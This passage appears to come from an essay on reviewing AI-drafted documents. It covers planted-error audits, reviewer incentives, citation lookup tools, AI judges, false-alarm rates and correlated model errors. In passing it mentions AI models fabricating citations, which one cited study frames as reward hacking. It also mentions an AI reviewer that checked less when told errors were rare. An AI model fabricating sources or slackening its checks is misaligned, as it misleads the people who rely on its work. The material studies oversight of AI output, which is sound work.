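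Epping and colleagues found a similar limit in a field experiment using the blood-cell task described earlier. People typically missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells. When they combined nine people's yes-or-no answers by majority vote, the group still missed 28%.

Asking people for probabilities worked better. Their combined estimates of the chance that an image showed a cancerous cell were too low. In one set, about three quarters of the images with a combined estimate of 29–43% were cancerous. After researchers corrected for this using images with known answers, the combined estimates missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of the healthy ones. Two lawyers reading a memorandum could do something similar by rating their doubts about each claim, then looking up any claim that both found slightly odd, even if neither would have objected to it alone.

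Two reviewers may catch even more errors if they have different jobs. One could verify the citations while the other lists what the draft should contain, without having seen it.

### Planted errors

A firm can plant errors in some drafts, record where they are and see which ones its reviewers find. Suppose it plants one error in each of 20 drafts out of 400, and the reviewers catch 12. Their detection rate is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. If they also find real errors in 6% of the other drafts, then about 10% of those drafts (6% ÷ 0.6) contain a real error, and about 4% go out with an error the reviewers missed.

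The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had falsified. The experts caught 44% of the false ratings overall, 29% of those two points off, and 55% of those four points off. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A firm that plants only glaring errors will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch and underestimate its AI's error rate.

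Planted errors can also give people a reason to check. When an employer pays for accuracy, careful checking becomes less likely to affect a worker's pay as AI errors become rarer. Yin and colleagues prove that an employer can avoid this problem by paying a bonus for each planted error that the worker corrects.

In the simplest case, the employer plants errors in a share ρ of tasks and pays a bonus b for each one corrected. The worker can't tell which tasks these are. As in the earlier pay example, a worker who puts in effort e catches a share e of errors, at a cost of e²/2. The worker's expected gain from the bonus is

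ρbe − e²/2.

Each additional unit of effort brings in ρb and costs e, so the worker stops at

e = ρb.

The AI's error rate doesn't appear in this formula. If the employer plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays a bonus of 10, effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the worker catches half of the errors, real and planted, whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%. The theorem also covers risk-averse workers and other assumptions about effort.

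The bonuses cost the employer an average of ρbe, or 0.25 per document. Getting the same effort by paying for each correct document cost 49.75 per document when p was 1%. The employer could instead plant errors in 1% of documents and pay a bonus of 50, for the same effort and average cost. But the worker would earn a bonus once in 200 documents instead of once in 40, and the employer would take five times as long to measure d. These figures exclude the work of making the planted errors and removing any that reviewers miss.

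The formula shows how to motivate checking, but it doesn't show how much checking is worthwhile. If an employer's AI becomes very reliable, the employer may do better to lower the bonus and accept less effort on checking.

### Making errors seem more common

Planted errors might also counter the prevalence effect, because reviewers would encounter errors more often. Airport security has long used this idea, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners afterwards whether they spotted them. A 2013 study by Jeremy Wolfe and others, cited by Epping and colleagues, showed that newly trained screeners, like volunteers in laboratories, miss more targets when targets are rare.

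The blood-cell experiment tested a similar approach on 290 people, who competed for prizes of up to $30 on a medical labelling app. Two thirds of the images supposedly needed labels, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells. The other third had known answers and were used to rank people in the contest. After labelling each of these, people learned whether they had been right. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some people and in 50% for others.

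People who saw more cancerous cells in the feedback images missed fewer of them in the images they had to label, even though cancerous cells were no more common in those images. They also wrongly flagged more healthy cells. They seem to have lowered their cutoff for calling a cell cancerous, and may not have become any better at telling the cells apart. For a lawyer checking a document, this would usually be a good tradeoff, because missed errors do more harm than needless flags.

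A lawyer's task differs in important ways, because an image takes seconds to judge and even the lower rate of 20% is high for errors in a good model's claims. But the experiment suggests a relatively safe way to plant errors. The researchers changed only the feedback images, and a firm could similarly plant errors only in practice documents, mix these into a reviewer's work, and leave the real drafts alone. Epping and colleagues recommend separate sets for training and measurement. The training set can contain enough errors to keep people alert, while the measurement set should contain them about as often as real work does.

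### Objections to planted errors

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors. Yin and colleagues show that a worker's effort on an ordinary task depends on how likely the worker thinks it is to contain a planted error. If the worker puts this likelihood at 4% instead of 5%, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If the worker can always spot the planted errors without checking, effort on ordinary tasks falls to zero.

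The most convincing planted errors are real ones that the AI made in the past and someone corrected. Altering a correct passage is easier, but the result may not look like the AI's usual mistakes. That matters less if finding the planted error takes the same checking as finding a real one. For example, an altered date in a quotation from a decision still works as a test if the reviewer can notice it only by opening the decision.

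A firm that plants errors for reviewers to find should include misdescribed cases, repealed rules and missing content as well as invented cases. If it planted only invented cases, reviewers would learn to search for each case name and check nothing else. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the seven that no system caught were all deletions.

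People may also resent being tested in secret, but the payment scheme works only if workers know that planted errors exist and what they earn by finding them. The employer has to hide only where the errors are. A fairer objection is that planted errors can make people check too much. In the search model's first example, the best checking time was 0.8 minutes per draft when p was 1%. If another 5% of drafts contained planted errors, and missing one counted as much as missing a real error, the reviewer would check each draft for 9.8 minutes. Over 1,000 drafts, the extra checking would take about 150 hours and save about 70 hours. Planted errors make sense where people check too little for the stakes, as Biro's doctors would have done if their patients had been real.

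The most serious objection to planting errors in drafts is that someone might file a document with a planted error still in it. If 5% of drafts contain a planted error and reviewers catch half of them, 2.5% of documents still have one after review. Suppose the AI itself makes an error in 1% of drafts and reviewers catch half of those too, leaving a real error in 0.5% of documents. The firm would then release as many planted errors as real ones if it failed to remove one in five of the planted errors that reviewers missed.

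Even if software automatically restored the correct passage and blocked filing until it had done so, a reviewer could already have copied the planted error into an email or changed the rest of the argument to fit it. Airport screeners don't have this problem because the fake weapon is only an image added to the X-ray. For court filings and messages to patients, it is much safer to plant errors only in practice documents that nobody will send.

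### One hour for twenty claims

Reviewers using these methods still have limited time, so they have to choose what to check. Suppose the lawyer has one hour for the memorandum on shift changes. For each possible check, they can multiply the chance of an error by the minutes it would waste if missed, then divide by the minutes the check takes. The result is the expected number of minutes saved later for each minute spent checking.

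The figures below are invented, on the assumption that each check finds the error it is meant to find. For missing content, "chance" means the probability that something important is absent and that the search would find it. "Loss" is the time wasted if an error is missed, minus the time needed to fix it now.

| Check | Chance of error | Loss (minutes) | Time to check (minutes) | Minutes saved per minute |
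|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the filing deadline correct and current? (1 claim) | 3% | 6,000 | 4 | 45 |
| Do the two main decisions support the advice? (2 claims) | 8% each | 3,000 | 12 each | 20 |
| Are the quotations exact? (3 claims) | 5% each | 600 | 2 each | 15 |
| Do the figures match the client's records? (4 claims) | 4% each | 300 | 1 each | 12 |
| Is an exception or contrary case missing? | 5% | 3,000 | 15 | 10 |
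| Do the supporting cases exist? (6 claims) | 2% each | 300 | 1 each | 6 |
| Do those six cases support the points? | 5% each | 300 | 10 each | 1.5 |
| Are the background facts right? (4 claims) | 1% each | 60 | 3 each | 0.2 |

Checking the first six rows takes 59 minutes and saves an average of 984 minutes. If the lawyer instead gave every claim three minutes, they wouldn't have time to read either of the decisions the advice depends on. If they spent the hour reading the six supporting cases, they would save only 90 minutes on average.

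The lawyer should depart from this order by writing an outline to check for missing content before opening the draft, because it is harder to think of what the draft left out after reading it. Links to the exact passages would shorten several of the other checks and might leave time to read one or two of the supporting cases.

Reading all six would take another hour and save an hour and a half, so the lawyer has a good argument for more time. If the document were a court brief, they would have to read those cases regardless of the table. The background facts aren't worth checking given these figures, but the 1% is only a guess. A lawyer who never checks any background facts won't find out if the guess is wrong, so they should occasionally look one up at random.

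## Can a second AI do the checking?

The lawyer with one hour for twenty claims could hand some of the checks to software. A program can check within seconds whether a cited case exists. It is much less reliable at telling whether the case supports the lawyer's point, and even worse at noticing what the memorandum leaves out.

### Looking up a source and judging it

A lookup tool searches databases for a citation and reports whether it found a match. *CheckIfExist* (2026), for example, presents a tool that looks up academic references in CrossRef, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. An AI judge is a language model that compares a passage with its source and assesses whether the source supports it.

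| What might be wrong | Lookup tool | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | Usually settles it if the names match too, but a failed search proves little | Unreliable without a database |
| The quotation isn't in the source | Settles it if the tool has the full text | Not needed |
| The source doesn't support the claim | Can't tell | Can often tell, with many mistakes |
| The source is out of date | Can tell only if the database records later changes | Can't tell from the source alone |
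| The draft leaves something out | Can't tell | Misses most cases |

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) includes a test claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a link to a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The link works and the book is on the right subject, so finding the error requires reading the book. A simple program tested whether each link opened, and six AI judges assessed whether each source was relevant and supported the claim. The judges were not unanimous on 378 decisions, often because a source was on the right topic but contradicted the claim.

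A failed lookup doesn't show that a source is invented, because the database may not include it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automated lookups agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. The researchers passed the 31,980 citations that the lookups couldn't confirm to a language model with web search. They accepted the rest without a second check, and they admit that this shortcut failed on their data.

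Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five lookup tools and found that the tools also misread references and gave inconsistent results. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) sensibly recommends that a person look at every reference that fails the check, instead of having it rejected automatically.

Lookups can still catch most invented cases, so Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested the harder question of whether a real case supports a legal claim. Verma gave fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google legal passages and the text each one cited. Verma had left some citations unchanged, replaced the case in others, and changed only the page number in others.

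The models caught 93–100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs, because they tended to accept any page on the right topic. Some of those misses may not be mistakes, since a neighbouring page can support the same claim. Legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's intended answers 84–88% of the time.

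### Errors planted in scientific papers

Other researchers have asked AI reviewers to find errors without telling them where to look. In Litvak's test of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven that every system missed were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that all measures had been reported.

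The score of 71 depends partly on how hard Litvak made the errors. The models found the first set so easily that Litvak replaced it with subtler errors. GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether the other 441 or so were right. The eleven systems in Litvak's ranking made 3,641 comments in total, many of which presumably overlap. An author using all eleven would have had to read about 364 comments per paper.

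In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used one GPT-5 model to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers and a second to filter out false alarms. They examined 316 of the remaining flags, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263 (83%). In a separate test, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the system caught 60%.

If it also caught 60% of the real mistakes, the 60 papers contained about 440, and it missed about 175 of them. But the planted mistakes may have been easier or harder than the real ones, so this is only a rough estimate.

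For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Errors that misdescribed a cited source were generally the hardest to catch. In the astrophysics papers, a system called Skepthical caught 47% of these errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. Skepthical always opened the cited papers before judging a claim. The AI agent Claude Code, one of the other systems, could also have downloaded them but never did.

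In machine learning, Skepthical caught 53% of the citation errors, and the best of the other systems caught 60%. Opening the papers gave no clear advantage there, apparently because the models already knew that literature well. At a law firm, a model might similarly be able to judge claims about famous cases from memory but need to open obscure ones. It would be safer to make the software open every case.

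### Why false alarms matter

A program that flags every sentence will catch every inserted error but be useless. In *GhostCite* (2026), a model called ERNIE came close to doing this. When asked to sort 50 valid references from 50 invalid ones, it flagged all the invalid ones and 44 of the valid ones.

Detection rates mean little without the false-alarm rate, the share of correct items that a checker flags. In Verma's test on court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong page numbers and wrongly flagged 35% of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 37% but wrongly flagged 4%. GPT-4o's higher detection rate may mostly reflect a greater tendency to flag citations, whether or not they were correct.

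Suppose one of the twenty citations in a brief has the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on briefs, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would have an 82% chance of catching it and raise about three false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 would have a 54% chance and raise about one false alarm. A lawyer could reasonably choose either, depending on how long it takes to dismiss a false alarm and how much harm a missed error would do.

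When errors are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the false-alarm rate looks low. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested software on academic references and found false-alarm rates from 4% to 70%. If 20 of 1,000 references were fabricated, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 18 and wrongly flag 158 real ones, so only about one flag in ten would be right.

When GPT-5.1 could search databases itself, it caught 97% of fabricated references instead of 84%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 48%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database didn't have it. Checking references with a lookup tool first and sending only the unclear ones to a model worked better. This caught 99% of fabrications with a false-alarm rate of about 4%, though Kim and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound because they developed the lookup tool alongside the test.

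The 83% that Bianchi and colleagues report is the share of flags that were right, which depends heavily on how many errors the documents contain. Their system raised 53 false alarms in 60 papers, or about 0.9 per paper. Suppose it raised false alarms at the same rate in 100 client memoranda, ten of which contained one error each. It would catch six of the ten errors and raise about 88 false alarms, so about one flag in 16 would be right.

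### Checking for what is missing

Fox and colleagues tested whether AI judges can find missing content in clinical notes. They checked notes against transcripts of the consultations, then removed, added or altered one fact in each. The judges read the transcript and the note.

Eight basic judge designs scored flawed notes and their correct versions. Their scores ranked the pairs correctly 79–94% of the time when the flaw was an inserted error, but only 50–63% of the time when it was a missing fact (guessing would give 50%). In real use, there is no correct version to compare against. Judges that gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether a note was accurate and complete flagged 40–42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the complete ones.

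Rewording the question and taking eight votes instead of one made little difference. Fox and colleagues think missing facts are hard to catch because they leave the model nothing to examine. They got better results by having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each was in the note. One version checked each fact separately. It caught 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact, with false alarms on 2.7% of the complete ones, and named the missing fact. Another version did everything in a single request and caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%, but gave only a score.

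This is an improvement, but a note that passes is not much safer than an unchecked one. If 20% of notes lack an important fact, about 14% of the notes that the second version passes will still lack one. Both versions also did badly when a fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note, for instance when the examination section omitted a finding that the conclusion relied on.

The transcript contains every fact Fox and colleagues were looking for, but a case that contradicts a legal memorandum's argument may not appear in the memorandum or in anything it cites. The list of items to check therefore has to come from another source, such as a new database search or the outline the lawyer wrote before opening the draft. A model could then check the draft against each item.

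### Two checkers with the same blind spots

Repeating an AI review may add very little. Feldman said he had put his brief through three rounds, and Litvak found that running the same model three times caught no additional errors. Using different models helps more, but how much depends on whether they miss different errors.

If they do, the overlap between their findings can show how many errors remain, as it can for two people auditing the same filings. Suppose two AI checkers review a long report and, after a person removes the false alarms, one has found 12 errors and the other 10, with eight on both lists. The first checker found eight of the second one's ten, so it seems to catch about 80% of errors. Its 12 errors would then be 80% of the total, which makes the total 15:

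12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15.

The two checkers found 14 different errors, and the capture–recapture method gives an estimate of about one more. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up again. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that inspectors using it need to know how many defects each found alone and how many both found. Here, one checker found four errors alone, the other found two alone, and both found the remaining eight.

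As with human auditors, shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If the report also had ten omissions that neither checker could detect, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 15, but the true total would be 25.

Even a partial overlap in blind spots can make the estimate misleading. Suppose a report has ten easy errors and ten hard ones, and each checker catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. On average, each finds 12, with nine in common, so together they find 15. The estimated total is 16, which would leave one error undiscovered, but the report has 20 errors and five remain.

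Litvak's results show that real systems can be far from independent. Seven in 100 errors escaped all eleven systems, whereas only about one in 6,500 would have if the systems had missed errors independently, each at its own rate.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap directly, on a task where AI judges chose the better of two answers. They calculated how many independent judges would provide as much evidence as n real ones with the formula

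n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4. They all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Buying the second AI from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that the developer made little difference among the leading models they tested. In both studies, more accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

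Combining checkers that work in different ways may be better. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical and Claude Code caught citation errors almost independently of each other. Two independent checkers with detection rates of 47% and 27% would together catch about 61% of errors.

### When one tool vouches for another

A firm might run a lookup tool first and show its report to an AI judge, but the judge could trust the report too much. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that AI models did this when looking for security flaws in computer code. The researchers also gave the models notes from a program that analyses code, after falsifying some of them to list a safety check wrongly as present or missing.

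False assurances did much more harm than false alarms. One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes but only 64% when the notes wrongly described the functions as protected. Four of seven other models did worse by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and sometimes improved it. The models tended to look for and find a check that a note described as missing, but they often repeated a note's claim that a check was present without looking further.

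The models differed, and at least one disputed false assurances more often than false alarms. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each note separately, it usually recognized false assurances, rejecting 76% of them and 79% of the false alarms. Showing it the results of those checks raised its accuracy by 12 percentage points when it was given false assurances. A second model's accuracy rose about half as much, a gain that could be due to chance.

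The effect may be larger or smaller in legal writing than in code. Still, it takes no extra work to give an AI judge the draft and the sources without telling it that another tool has already approved them.

### Does an AI check make people less careful?

A second AI checker may make human reviewers miss more errors. In Galletta's proofreading experiment, the stronger students missed more of the unflagged errors when Microsoft Word was checking the letter. Word checked the language rather than the facts, so an AI reviewer could affect a lawyer more or less than this. The danger is probably greatest when a tool's approval is easy to misread. For example, a lawyer could take a green tick that means "this case exists" as permission not to read the case.

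A reviewer can reasonably spend less time checking if an AI has already removed some of the errors. In the first example of the search model, the reviewer should check for 12.3 minutes when 10% of drafts contain an error. If an AI check removes 60% of those errors, 7.8 minutes is enough. The same share of documents would still go out with an error, so the only benefit would be the time saved. But this assumes that the remaining errors are no harder to find, and the errors an AI misses may well be subtler.

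The more errors the AI catches, the less carefully people need to check the rest. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60% of errors and always fixes what the AI flags. If the AI also catches 60%, the reviewer could stop reading the rest and no more errors would escape than before. If it catches only 25%, roughly the share of missing facts caught by the more cautious of Fox's two versions, the reviewer must still catch about 47% of the remaining errors to match the result without AI.

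A firm can reduce this risk by having the reviewer finish before seeing the AI's comments, although a reviewer who knows that an AI check is coming may still read less carefully.

### The case for AI checking

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored or tired. If it starts each document afresh, it also has no memory of a long run of clean drafts, so its detection rate doesn't have to fall when errors become rarer. That would address one of the main weaknesses of human review. But the model's instructions can bring the weakness back, as they did for the Claude reviewer that looked fewer things up when told that errors were rare. A firm should therefore leave the drafter's track record out of the instructions.

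AI checking is also very cheap. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper in Litvak's test, or roughly four cents for each planted error it caught. At the $575 an hour that Failla allowed for MacMull's work, 30 cents pays for about two seconds of a lawyer's time. Even if AI checks caught only one serious error in every 1,000 documents, catching that error would cost $300, and missing it could waste days.

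The larger burden is the time people spend dealing with the flags. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, which would take about 51 minutes to read and judge at a minute each. As drafts improve, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms, and people may start dismissing flags without looking at them.

Software is therefore most useful for checks that leave little for a person to judge. In the lawyer's one-hour plan, confirming that six supporting cases exist and that three quotations are exact takes 12 minutes. Lookup tools with access to the full decisions could do most of both checks, giving the lawyer time to read one of the six cases.
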